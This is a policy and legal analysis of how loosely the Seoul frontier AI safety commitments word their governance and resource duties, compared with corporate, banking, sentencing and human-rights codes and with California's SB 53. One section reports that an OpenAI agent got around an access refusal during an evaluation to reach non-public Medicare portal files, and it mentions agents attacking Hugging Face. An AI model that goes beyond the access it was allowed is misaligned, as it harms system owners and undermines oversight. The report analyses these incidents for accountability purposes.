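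The missing sanction is the most damaging of the six omissions, because without it the other five have little consequence for signatories. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates six ways of governing AI and gives its top mark for accountability to the American regulator of medical devices, which can issue recalls and withdraw a device's authorisation. It calls the AI companies' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six. The ratings are one analyst's, and he presents his findings as hypotheses, but the difference in powers doesn't depend on his scores.

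### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was running on an unreleased model during an internal evaluation that included research on medical spending. It saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

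Documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament show who acted and when. The dates below follow the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and are in Australian time.

| Date | Who acted | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent | Reached the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | Documented the incident during a review of past runs | 54 |
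| 10 September | The same team | Emailed a mailbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff | Found the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | The same staff | Confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials | Learned of the incident | 92 |

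OpenAI therefore took about eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to report it. The government caused the last nine days of delay, though a phone call to a minister would have avoided them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" and that its method of notification was unacceptable.

OpenAI attributed the four weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported. But on 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the response was "not good enough" and that the company had learned to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

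#### Whether late notice counts

A signatory probably doesn't breach paragraph VI by being late to tell the owner of a computer system that a model has broken into it. In VI, signatories promise to adhere to paragraphs I–V, none of which requires them to tell the owner at all. The preamble includes a promise "to work toward information sharing", but VI doesn't cover the preamble. Paragraph VII concerns transparency about how a company implements its commitments, which is different from telling a victim about an incident.

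The best counter-argument treats the notice as a mitigation under paragraph III, because anyone else could have used the weakness until Services Australia knew about it. However, paragraph III covers mitigations that keep risks within a company's thresholds, and those thresholds are for severe risks. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The strict reading doesn't change what paragraph III covers, because it makes the means in paragraph VI compulsory without adding anything to paragraphs I–V.

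The eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the incident offer a stronger basis for alleging a breach. Paragraph I commits signatories to assess risks across a model's life, and paragraph II commits them to monitor how close it is to a threshold. An agent working around a refusal of access is relevant evidence for both, even if the files involved are mundane. OpenAI found the incident only because it reviewed past runs after its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

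The company told the Australian inquiry that it has since begun monitoring models in real time during training, with an alarm for unintended contact with the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that this let it warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was also spending more than $500,000 a day, and using around 7,000 dedicated chips, to search about 50 petabytes of data for earlier incidents.

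On the strict reading, these figures support but don't prove a charge that OpenAI devoted too few resources to monitoring in June. Clearing a backlog takes more resources than monitoring runs as they happen, and a measure that looks obvious in October may not have looked necessary in June. On the lenient reading, the charge fails whatever the figures show, because the commitment covers only resources for maintaining a governance framework. OpenAI could add that paragraph I requires assessments during training only "as appropriate".

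#### Who was responsible

OpenAI's security team recorded the incident and sent the email. It is much less clear who was responsible for deciding when to tell a government, and which part of it to tell. "I think people were thinking about this as a technical situation", Kwon told the inquiry, and he said they had wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He also said the company had been trying to come up with a standard for its "voluntary actions". Days before the email, OpenAI had said publicly that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment (AI behaviour that its developers did not intend), according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

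These remarks suggest that staff were still working out a rule as the delay grew. That would be a gap in a governance framework in the usual sense, but not necessarily in the one that VI requires, whose roles are for carrying out I–V. A more important question is whether senior leaders were told. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the company notified the government. HeadTopics reposts other outlets' news, so this is weak evidence, and it doesn't establish whether Altman knew about the breach. If he didn't, three weeks after the security team had documented it, a strict reader could fairly ask what "internal accountability" had meant in practice. If he did, the company had a better way to notify the government than a public mailbox and didn't use it.

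There was arguably a breach over monitoring, and possibly one over escalation, under the strict reading but not the lenient one. Kwon's apology concerned Australians' reasonable expectations, and he could make it without conceding anything about the Seoul commitments.

Australian law left the decision to notify to the companies. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty. On 10 November the government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting of such incidents and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. According to HeadTopics, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. HeadTopics also reported that the police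 had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### When a voluntary promise becomes a deceptive claim

A company can face legal consequences for a voluntary promise if it misleads people about keeping it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive commercial practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The messaging company Snapchat had no general duty to make photos disappear, but it told users that they would. In 2014 it settled with the FTC, which had found that recipients could easily save the photos. Snapchat accepted twenty years of outside privacy monitoring but paid no fine, which the FTC generally can't obtain for a first deception of this kind.

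The ban does not cover general boasts, which lawyers call puffery. A café may advertise "the best coffee in town" without conducting a survey, but it may not advertise "100 per cent Colombian beans" if half come from Vietnam. Customers can rely on the claim about beans, and a court can test it.

If a signatory advertised that it had assigned "sufficient resources" to safety, the FTC would have no number to prove false. It would be much riskier for a company with only twelve testers to claim that forty people test every model for at least 20 days.

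Vagueness therefore protects a company, but ambiguity can expose it to liability. Under the 1983 statement, a seller whose claim has two meanings to reasonable consumers is liable if one of them is false. Suppose Birch tells its customers, "We assign sufficient resources to adhere to the Seoul commitments", but staffs only the team that maintains its governance framework. The narrow reading of the resources clause is a good defence against an accusation of breaking the pledge, but Birch's lawyers could not easily use it against an accusation of misleading the public if most customers would understand the clause in the wide sense.

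The FTC would still have to show that the statement mattered to customers, and few people choose a chatbot because of a governance framework. A promise also isn't false merely because the company later breaks it. The case is stronger if the company never meant to keep the promise, or keeps claiming to honor it after breaking it.

### Hewlett-Packard and Cigna

Investors have made a similar argument under American securities law, which forbids false or misleading statements that would matter to a reasonable investor. Two federal appeals courts have rejected it in cases about wording much like that of paragraph VI. Their rulings are most relevant to signatories with shares listed in the United States, such as Microsoft and Nvidia.

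The Hewlett-Packard case concerned the company's code of ethics, its Standards of Business Conduct. The company had strengthened the code after a 2006 scandal in which investigators working for it obtained private phone records by deceit. Mark Hurd, its chief executive and chairman, publicly promoted the code. In 2010 he resigned after an inquiry into his relationship with a contractor found that he had violated it, including by submitting inaccurate expense reports. The share price fell, and a union pension fund sued, alleging that Hurd and the company had misled investors by promoting a code he was violating.

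The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal of the suit in 2017. It held that a code of ethics is "inherently aspirational". Such a code sets out how people in the company ought to behave without assuring anyone that they all do, so Hurd's misconduct did not make it false. The company's silence about the misconduct wasn't misleading either, because promoting ethical conduct doesn't imply that nobody will fall short. The judges also thought the code immaterial to investors. American rules effectively require listed companies to publish one, and if each code were a guarantee, almost any executive misconduct would become securities fraud.

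Cigna, a health insurer, had made statements about compliance, which sound more factual. In 2012 it bought HealthSpring, which sold private plans under Medicare, the American health programme for older people. In January 2016 the federal agency that runs Medicare barred Cigna from enrolling new customers in these plans because of serious rule violations. Shareholders, including Minohor Singh, pointed to annual reports in which Cigna said it had compliance policies and procedures and expected to keep devoting significant resources to compliance. They also cited an ethics pamphlet that stressed acting with integrity.

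In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) the Second Circuit, which covers New York, called the suit "a creative attempt to recast corporate mismanagement as securities fraud" and upheld its dismissal. The judges considered the pamphlet a textbook case of puffery. They found the compliance statements too generic for an investor to rely on, and noted that Cigna had surrounded them with warnings that the regulations were complex and uncertain, which a reader would have taken as a sign of caution.

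Cigna's wording about policies, procedures and significant resources closely resembles paragraph VI's "governance frameworks" and "sufficient resources". A signatory that told its investors only that it adheres to paragraph VI could probably expect the same result.

The Second Circuit distinguished Cigna's statements from those in a 2014 case about JinkoSolar, a Chinese solar panel maker. JinkoSolar's share prospectus had described its pollution-control equipment and 24-hour monitoring teams. Investors alleged that the equipment was already failing to prevent serious pollution. The court let their suit proceed because such a specific description could reassure a reader that the system was working.

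Together, the rulings give legal advisers an obvious reason to prefer vague wording. A company that describes its risk committee, the committee's veto and its quarterly audits makes claims to investors that may turn out to be false, while Meta's earlier phrase, "a leadership team", contained almost nothing that could. However, the courts decided whether the statements were fraud, which is a serious charge, and not whether the companies had kept their word. Hurd, for example, plainly hadn't followed the code he promoted.

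### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, describes internal governance about as loosely as paragraph VI does. A large frontier developer's published framework must cover the subject, but the law does not require it to provide for a risk committee, an internal auditor or a veto.

However, the developer must comply with what it has published, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, whether or not they signed the Seoul commitments.

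Birch's case is much simpler under SB 53, if the company is large enough. If its framework promises new tests after further training, its August release without them departed from that framework. Nobody has to interpret "including by", show that customers were misled or find an investor who lost money. SB 53 also provides one of the safeguards that Elm lacks. Large developers must give staff a way to report certain dangers anonymously and must pass these reports to their officers and directors at least quarterly.

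One weakness of this approach is that a developer can reduce its exposure by promising less. It can replace "will" with "may" if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it then has to comply only with the new wording. The law limits this by listing topics that a framework must cover, but a company can cover them in noncommittal language. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation also remains legally unclear. The maximum penalty is modest too, at 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the law covers and a far smaller share for the largest.

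SB 53 would probably not have made OpenAI tell Australia sooner. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. For a discovery on 12 August, the deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before the email. But the law limits "critical safety incident" to events such as deaths or injuries after a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent reading aggregate health statistics without permission doesn't obviously fit any of these, and the report would have gone to California's government, not Australia's. California's attorney general could still have acted if OpenAI's framework had promised to notify the owners of affected systems within a fixed time and the company had missed the deadline.

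## How codes for companies, banks and compliance programmes word the same duties

SB 53 gives a company's own loose wording legal force without making it more precise. Older instruments outside AI have used loose wording for decades. Britain's code for listed companies, the international principles for banks, the American sentencing rules for companies and the UN's principles on business and human rights each contain a clause on responsibility and resources that resembles paragraph VI. None sets an amount of resources, and they differ a good deal in what happens when someone asks whether the resources were enough.

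### Obligation, precision and delegation

The legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal offered a way to compare such texts in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They rate a norm on three dimensions:

- **Obligation** is how far the norm legally binds the people it addresses.
- **Precision** is how clearly it defines the conduct that it requires, permits or forbids.
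- **Delegation** is how far it gives a third party authority to interpret it, apply it and settle disputes about it.

Law is hard when it is strong on all three dimensions and soft when it is weaker on any of them. A speed limit is hard law. An office kitchen notice that says "please leave this room tidy" is weak on all three, since nobody has to obey it, "tidy" could mean several things, and no one has the job of deciding. A law against careless driving is in between. It binds every driver, and although "careless" is vague, police officers and magistrates apply the word every week, so after enough cases a driver has a fair idea of what it covers.

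Abbott and Snidal count a binding duty as hard law if it is already precise or if courts or detailed regulations can make it precise later. Vague wording can therefore become precise over time, provided that somebody has the authority to define it. They were writing about agreements between states, so their scheme applies to companies' promises only by analogy.

### Comply or explain in the UK Corporate Governance Code

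The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a British regulator, sets out similar duties in the 2024 UK Corporate Governance Code. A company's board should ensure that the "necessary resources" are in place for the company to meet its objectives, and should maintain an effective framework for risk management and internal control. These duties are much the same as those in paragraph VI, but their purpose is the company's success and the protection of its investors, so safety matters under the Code only as far as it affects either of these.

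The duties on resources and the control framework are both principles, which are general and which companies must apply. The Code also has more specific "comply or explain" provisions, meaning a company must either follow each one or publicly state that it has not and why. For example, one provision limits a chair to nine years on the board, but a company may keep its chair for twelve if it explains why.

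The Code is soft law, so companies do not have to follow its provisions. However, the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024) states that the UK Listing Rules, which are binding, require companies in the main listing categories to apply the Code's principles and either comply with its provisions or explain why they have not. The Financial Conduct Authority, which makes the Listing Rules, can fine a company that breaks them.

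The board is the first to interpret the Code's wording. It decides what resources are necessary and which controls matter, with help from optional FRC guidance. The Chartered Governance Institute's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* mentions anecdotal evidence that some investors treat this guidance as part of the Code, so it can become a little more like a requirement without anyone deciding that it should. The company then publishes a statement in its annual report naming any provision it departed from. Shareholders can question the directors about the statement, and the FRC assesses the reports of 100 randomly chosen companies each year.

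A poor explanation has no automatic penalty. The FRC leaves investors to decide whether an explanation is satisfactory and to hold the directors to account if it isn't. Investors can vote against a director's re-election, which is a real consequence at a company with many independent shareholders. But the chief executive of Cedar, the invented company, holds 60 per cent of the votes and could outvote all the other shareholders.

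#### What Alder would have to write

The FRC has gradually given "explain" a fairly definite meaning. Its *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) lists five marks of a good explanation. The company sets out the background, gives a convincing reason for its alternative, considers the risks and how it will reduce them, indicates whether and when it will comply, and writes clearly and persuasively.

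Suppose Alder, the forty-person start-up without a governance framework, had to comply or explain. It might write that it is too small for a separate risk team, and that its founder takes every release decision because she knows the tests best (reason). If she fell ill, a release might go ahead unchecked, so an outside adviser must approve any release in her absence (risk and mitigation). Alder will adopt a written framework when it reaches a hundred staff, or by the following June if that comes sooner (timing). An investor could challenge every part of this explanation, which is much harder to do with the FRC's examples of poor ones. One says only that the directors "have determined that [the Chair] continues to lead the Board effectively".

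The preamble to the Seoul commitments contains something like "explain", because signatories promise to publish changes to their approaches and the reasons for them. But that promise applies only when an approach changes, and Alder never had a framework, so it has no change to explain. Paragraph VII would still oblige Alder to be open about how it implements paragraph VI, but Alder could describe what it does without pointing out what it lacks. Under comply or explain, a company reports the gap every year until it closes it.

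#### The declaration under Provision 29

The Code's newest duty is more demanding. Under Provision 29, a board reviews its risk management and internal control framework at least once a year. In the annual report, it describes how it did the review, declares whether its material controls were effective on the balance sheet date, and describes any that were not and what it is doing about them. The duty applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so the first declarations will appear in 2027.

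"Material" is about as vague as "sufficient", and the FRC has declined to define it precisely. The FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster* reports that most companies seem to have settled on 30 to 50 material controls, but the FRC will not recommend a number or comment on a company's choice. Companies need not list the controls, describe how they tested them or hire an outside checker.

Birch's case shows how much such a declaration can leave out. Birch released a retrained model in August without testing it again. Suppose it fixed its procedure in October and its financial year ends on 31 December. Its board could declare the controls effective without mentioning the August failure, because the FRC doesn't expect companies to report failures they have fixed by the balance sheet date. It does expect them to report on problems that became public during the year. The duty would still have had some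 value in October, because Birch's directors knew they would soon have to put their names to a statement about the procedure.

According to Mondaq's *Corporate Law Update* (2026), Provision 29 has in effect replaced a stricter British plan to require a formal statement on internal controls by law. The government has since abandoned the bill that contained that plan.

### What British companies actually write

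Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud tested the system in *Corporate Governance in the UK: Is the Comply or Explain Approach Working?* (2010). They recorded whether 245 non-financial companies complied with the code of the time between 1998 and 2004, and how they explained any departures. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave a standard explanation that would have suited almost any company.

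Arcot and Bruno's companion paper, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, found that the companies that departed from the code for genuine reasons performed better than the rest, while merely following the code was not associated with better performance. This supports flexibility, although successful companies may also feel freer to depart from the code and more confident explaining why.

For more recent years, the FRC's annual samples show how many companies out of 100 disclosed a departure from at least one provision.

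| Year of review | Companies disclosing a departure, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 73 |
| 2023 | 63 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 25 |
| 2026 | 39 |

The first four figures are from the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) and the last is from its *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), which announced the first review under the 2024 Code. The FRC draws a new sample each year, so some movement is chance. If the true rate had stayed the same, roughly one pair of samples in thirty would differ by as much as 25 and 39 do. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026) reports that the FRC regards 39 as broadly in line with a longer-term pattern of about a third. That fits the last three reviews, which average 31, but not the two before them. The earlier fall was probably partly due to a provision on executive pensions,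 which used to produce many departures but produced only three in 2025.

A low number may reflect poor reporting. The FRC thinks that investors and their advisers have come to treat departures with suspicion, and that companies respond by claiming full compliance in stock phrases. It found several companies that had reported full compliance despite a clear departure that they had neither disclosed nor explained. A rise to 39 may therefore mean that British companies are reporting more candidly, rather than that their governance has got worse.

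Nearly all the companies in the 2026 sample that departed from a provision named it, but the FRC still found the quality of their explanations inconsistent. Reports also tended to describe what a board had discussed or decided without explaining what had changed as a result. Penalties inside companies seem rare, as all but one of the companies had rules for withholding or recovering executives' pay, but only one reported using them.

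Company reporting on controls partly tests whether a tighter duty has any effect. The older version of Provision 29 already called on boards to monitor their controls and report on them, but did not require a declaration. In the 2023 sample, the FRC found that 84 companies reported a review, 69 reported on effectiveness, and only 27 covered all their material controls. By 2026, 92 companies reported that they were preparing for the upcoming declaration. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate Reporting* (2026) reports that a number of companies had already disclosed weaknesses found in their reviews. The 2027 reports will be much better evidence, because preparing for a declaration is easier than making one.

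Britain's experience suggests that a signatory's public report under paragraph VII would probably be little more than a sentence of reassurance if nobody studied it closely. British companies have published explanations for more than thirty years, and many are still little more than that, even though regulators and investors read them. Those readers have, however, built up examples and criteria for rejecting such explanations, while readers of the Seoul reports have had to borrow theirs from elsewhere.

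### A bank's risk function

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, issued its *Corporate governance principles for banks* in 2015 as guidelines, which it cannot force banks to follow. Under Principle 6, banks should have an independent risk management function, led by a chief risk officer, with "sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board".

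Paragraph VI also uses the phrase "sufficient resources". G42's governance board, Cohere's chief scientist and other holders of safety roles may or may not have the other three items on the Basel list. A risk officer with two hundred analysts can still fail if the head of trading outranks her (stature), sets her bonus (independence) or reads her reports before the directors do (access).

The paragraphs under the principle, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Principle 6* (2015), make the risk management function responsible for overseeing risk-taking across the bank and give it the authority to do so. Its staff identify the important risks, assess them and measure the bank's exposure to them. BIS's *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, a summary, says the board or its risk committee should approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer. The full guidelines add that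 the board or committee should also approve the officer's budget, and that the officer should have no responsibility for revenue-generating business. If the officer is removed, the bank should announce it and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

This last point shows how a vague word such as "independence" can be given a practical test. Under paragraph VI, a signatory could dismiss its head of safety, replace her with the head of sales, tell nobody, and still have assigned the role. A bank that followed the guidelines would need to have its directors vote on the dismissal, announce it publicly and be ready to explain it to the supervisor.

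National supervisors largely decide what "sufficient" means. They can read a bank's internal reports, meet its directors and compare its risk staff with those of similar banks, so the word comes to mean something like "no worse than a well-run bank of this size and kind". The public sees little of this process. If a supervisor finds that a bank falls short, it can order changes, require the bank to hold more capital or restrict its business.

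The supervisors get their powers from national or European law, which sometimes also imposes the duty. The EU's 2013 directive on capital requirements obliges member states to ensure that a bank's risk function has "sufficient authority, stature, resources and access to the management body". The drafters could make the duty binding without making its wording more exact because supervisors were already there to apply it.

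A supervisor can do a lot with a general standard. Staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. No statute specified how many compliance staff the bank had to employ, but in February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and controls. The restriction lasted until June 2025. The Federal Reserve was acting under American law, not the Basel principles, but both are concerned with whether the board oversees risk properly and whether the people responsible for controls are effective.

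The case also shows that supervisors can give meaning to a code's wording only if they ask the right questions in time. Bank employees had been opening such accounts for years before any authority took strong action, even though examiners had access throughout.

### Adequate resources in American sentencing

US law rewards companies that meet a similarly worded requirement. The US Sentencing Commission writes guidelines for judges on how to punish crimes, including crimes by companies. Section 8B2.1 describes an effective compliance and ethics programme, meaning a company's arrangements for preventing and detecting crime by its own people. One of the programme's seven minimum elements is that specific individuals must have day-to-day responsibility for it, with "adequate resources, appropriate authority, and direct access" to the board or a committee of it.

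The section is soft law. It uses "shall" throughout but does not require any company to have a programme. Whether a company has a good one matters when a court sentences it, and since a Supreme Court decision in 2005 the guidelines have only advised judges. A good programme can still be a large advantage.

A court calculates a fine by multiplying a base amount, which depends on the offence, by a range of multipliers that depends on a culpability score. The score starts at 5, which gives multipliers of 1 to 2. An effective compliance programme takes off three points, and a score of 2 gives multipliers of 0.4 to 0.8. If the base amount is $10 million and nothing else affects the score, the fine range falls from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. A company loses the reduction if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence after learning of it.

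In a 2022 review of these guidelines, the Sentencing Commission found that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received the reduction. Almost nine in ten of those sentenced had no compliance programme. These numbers are weak evidence of how well programmes work, because a company whose programme prevents crime is not sentenced. But they do mean that judges have had few occasions to rule on what "adequate resources" are.

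Most large corporate cases end in a settlement or a decision not to prosecute, and the Justice Department considers the quality of the company's compliance programme in both. Its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* lists questions for prosecutors to ask. This report uses the September 2024 revision for comparison.

The department describes the list as "neither a checklist nor a formula". It covers three broad matters: whether the programme is well designed, whether the company gives it adequate resources and authority, and whether it works in practice.

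Prosecutors ask whether a company has enough compliance staff to audit, document and act on what they find, and whether it has ever refused "requests for resources by compliance and control functions", and on what grounds. The 2024 edition added a comparison between the technology a company uses to find business opportunities and the technology it uses to manage risks. The department therefore combines the task measure with something close to the share measure, and pays particular attention to refusals. Its question about refusals would bring out evidence like the account OpenAI's Superalignment researchers gave of their rejected requests for chips.

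Good answers can spare a company from prosecution. In 2012 the Justice Department prosecuted Garth Peterson, a managing director at the bank Morgan Stanley, for evading its internal controls in a Chinese property deal. It declined to prosecute the bank. Among its reasons, it cited records showing that Morgan Stanley had trained Peterson on anti-corruption law seven times and reminded him of it at least 35 times. Companies noticed that such records can help them avoid prosecution, which can also lead them to run training mainly to have it on record.

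None of this would apply to a signatory merely because it tested a dangerous model badly. Prosecutors ask their questions when they suspect a crime, and releasing an inadequately tested model may not be a crime.

### Principle 19 of the UN Guiding Principles

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are the closest match to paragraph VI. John Ruggie drafted them as a UN special representative, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. Under Principle 19, a company that finds harmful effects on human rights should act to address them. Doing this effectively requires that responsibility "is assigned to the appropriate level and function" and that decision-making, budgets and oversight "enable effective responses".

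The wording is as open as Seoul's, although "enable effective responses" leans towards the result measure, since a budget that allows only an ineffective response would fall short. Other principles in the document call on companies to track how well their responses work and report publicly on them. Companies have no legal duty to do any of this.

The UN's human rights office has published a guide to the text, and a UN working group promotes it, but neither can rule on a complaint against a company. The OECD offers a partial substitute through its guidelines for multinational companies, which took up the same ideas in 2011. Governments that adhere to the guidelines run offices called national contact points, which receive complaints. These offices can offer mediation and publish a statement on the case, but they can't fine anyone, and the company may refuse to take part.

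France has made part of this binding. A 2017 law requires the country's largest companies to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to people and the environment. In December 2023, after a trade union sued, a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan. With that ruling, the courts began to decide what an adequate plan contains.

Elsewhere, much of the pressure comes from outsiders such as the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which scores large companies on their public documents. One indicator covers the duties in Principle 19 almost exactly. A company earns marks for identifying who at senior level is responsible for human rights, and more for describing how it allocates day-to-day responsibility, resources and expertise. This turns a vague clause into two things a reader can look for. But for the second, companies only have to describe how they allocate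 resources, not state an amount, so a company with three overworked specialists can score as well as one with thirty.

The benchmark's 2020 edition, published nine years after the UN endorsed the principles, scored 229 companies. About 46 per cent received no marks on any of the five indicators for human rights due diligence, which cover identifying harms, assessing them, acting on them, tracking the results and reporting. This is indirect evidence about Principle 19, because due diligence is the work to which companies are supposed to assign people and money. As with SaferAI's scores for AI companies, a zero may mean that a company did the work but did not disclose it.

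### Where paragraph VI differs

The table rates all five texts on Abbott and Snidal's dimensions. The ratings are judgements, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| Text | Words on resources | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph VI | "sufficient resources" | Low: a voluntary promise | Low | None |
| UK Corporate Governance Code | "necessary resources" | Medium: binding duty to apply principles and to comply or explain | Low on resources, medium on controls | Medium: investors judge, and regulators check some reports |
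| Basel principles | "sufficient ... resources" | Low alone, high where law repeats them | Low on resources, medium on the risk officer | High in practice: national supervisors |
| US Sentencing Guidelines | "adequate resources" | Low: no duty to have a programme, but a benefit | Low on resources, medium on roles | High: judges, and prosecutors in practice |
| UN Principle 19 | Budgets that "enable effective responses" | Low, except where national law takes it up | Low | Low: contact points without sanctions |

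The second column contains four ways of saying "enough", and risk management standards are generally no more precise. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares such standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. It finds that the standards stress sufficient resources, while most of the frameworks are ambiguous about them or don't address them. Paragraph VI's wording on resources is therefore ordinary, but by raising the subject at all, the paragraph goes further than many of the documents that companies wrote to implement it.

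The Seoul commitments' wording on roles is weaker than that of Basel or the American guidelines. Basel calls for a named post protected against quiet dismissal, and the American guidelines call for specific individuals with direct access to the board. Elm, the invented company where no director has seen the governance memo, would not meet either standard.

Paragraph VI differs from the banking and compliance codes somewhat in precision and much more in the powers and consequences attached to it. If the EU's banking directive used the wording of paragraph VI, supervisors would lose some useful terms, such as "stature", but they could still see the banks' documents and order changes. Within a few years they would probably have rebuilt much of the missing content. If paragraph VI used the wording of the American guidelines, Elm would be in breach, and outsiders could make a clearer charge against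 it. But nobody would have the right to see Elm's memo, and nothing would follow if someone did see it.

One argument for leaving delegation out in 2024 is that an inexperienced interpreter might have fixed the wrong meaning early, for example by accepting a percentage of staff as sufficient. Bank supervisors and prosecutors can recognise an inadequate programme because they have seen hundreds of others, but nobody had seen hundreds of frontier AI companies. However, interpreters gain experience by examining cases, which requires access. The EU Code of Practice provides for this by having companies report to the AI Office. Under the Seoul commitments, METR and SaferAI can compare what companies choose to publish, but neither can require a company to share its list of refused requests.

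## Whether loosely worded self-regulation changes conduct

The case for wording as open as paragraph VI's rests on four premises, supplied by different people. Frontier AI science is unsettled, so exact duties would soon go out of date. The signatories differ too much for one internal structure to suit them all. Stricter wording would have driven some of them away. And practice, helped by later laws, will gradually give the loose wording a definite meaning.

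### When a rule is cheaper than a standard

The signatories cite "the evolving state of the science" in their preamble (AGORA's copy) as the reason their approaches may change. Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) offers a way to test this reasoning. It distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what they require. "Keep the fridge below five degrees" is a rule, because its author decided the content before any cook acted. "Store food safely" is a standard, because an inspector decides afterwards whether a particular fridge was cold enough.

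Rules usually take more work to create than standards, since someone has to work out the right answer first. Standards usually take more work to use, since every cook and every inspector has to work out what "safely" means. A rule therefore tends to save work overall when it covers many similar decisions.

Suppose experts need 1,000 hours to write a good rule on when to retest a model, and a company then needs 5 hours to apply it to each release. Under a loosely worded standard, each release takes 55 hours of work and argument about what is adequate. The rule saves 50 hours per release, so it makes up for its drafting time after 20 releases. If the signatories together release 60 models a year and the rule lasts a year, it takes 1,300 hours in total, compared with 3,300 under the standard. But if new findings force a rewrite every three months, each version covers only 15 releases, and the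 rule takes more time than the standard, 1,075 hours compared with 825.

Unsettled science therefore justifies leaving some things open, such as which test best reveals a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, but not most of what paragraph VI covers. A company can decide who may stop a release, or whether its auditor reports to the board, without knowing anything about next year's models. The UK government had listed arrangements like these in its guide seven months before Seoul. A rule can also be as short as "Tell the board who approves each release." Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate question from when someone decides its content.

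Kaplow also assumes in his comparison that an adjudicator eventually applies a standard's words to what someone did. Nobody has that job for paragraph VI, so its open wording has taken little effort partly because nobody has done the work of applying it.

### Differences among the signatories

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called it a world first to have so many leading companies "from so many different parts of the globe" agree to the same commitments, according to Computer Weekly. He was praising the range of companies, not defending the wording, but it is hard to see how a single committee structure could have suited both Amazon and a young start-up. British evidence also gives some support to flexibility, because companies that departed from the corporate governance code for genuine reasons did better than the rest.

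But a drafter can allow for differences between companies without leaving the structure unspecified. "Comply or explain" does this, as do the EU Code's simpler versions for smaller companies. Either method would have let Alder, the fictional forty-person start-up, run itself as it liked while showing outsiders what it had chosen.

The signatories' differences also matter less than the list suggests. Paragraphs I–V apply only to frontier AI, which few companies can afford to build, and a company that can pay for the chips can probably also pay somebody outside the product team to check a release. These differences therefore support letting companies choose the form of their arrangements, but give much less support to leaving out functions such as that check.

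### Six companies and a tighter text

Carnegie Endowment (2025), an analysis from a Washington think tank, argues that industry buy-in will be critical to governing frontier AI. It says voluntary commitments offer flexible ways to win that buy-in and can create a baseline for later consensus without replacing regulation. It also notes that most Chinese companies were conspicuously absent, with only one Chinese frontier developer among the signatories. Loose wording had not been enough to bring the others in. Two more Chinese companies joined the following month, and since the text hadn't changed, something other than its wording presumably persuaded them.

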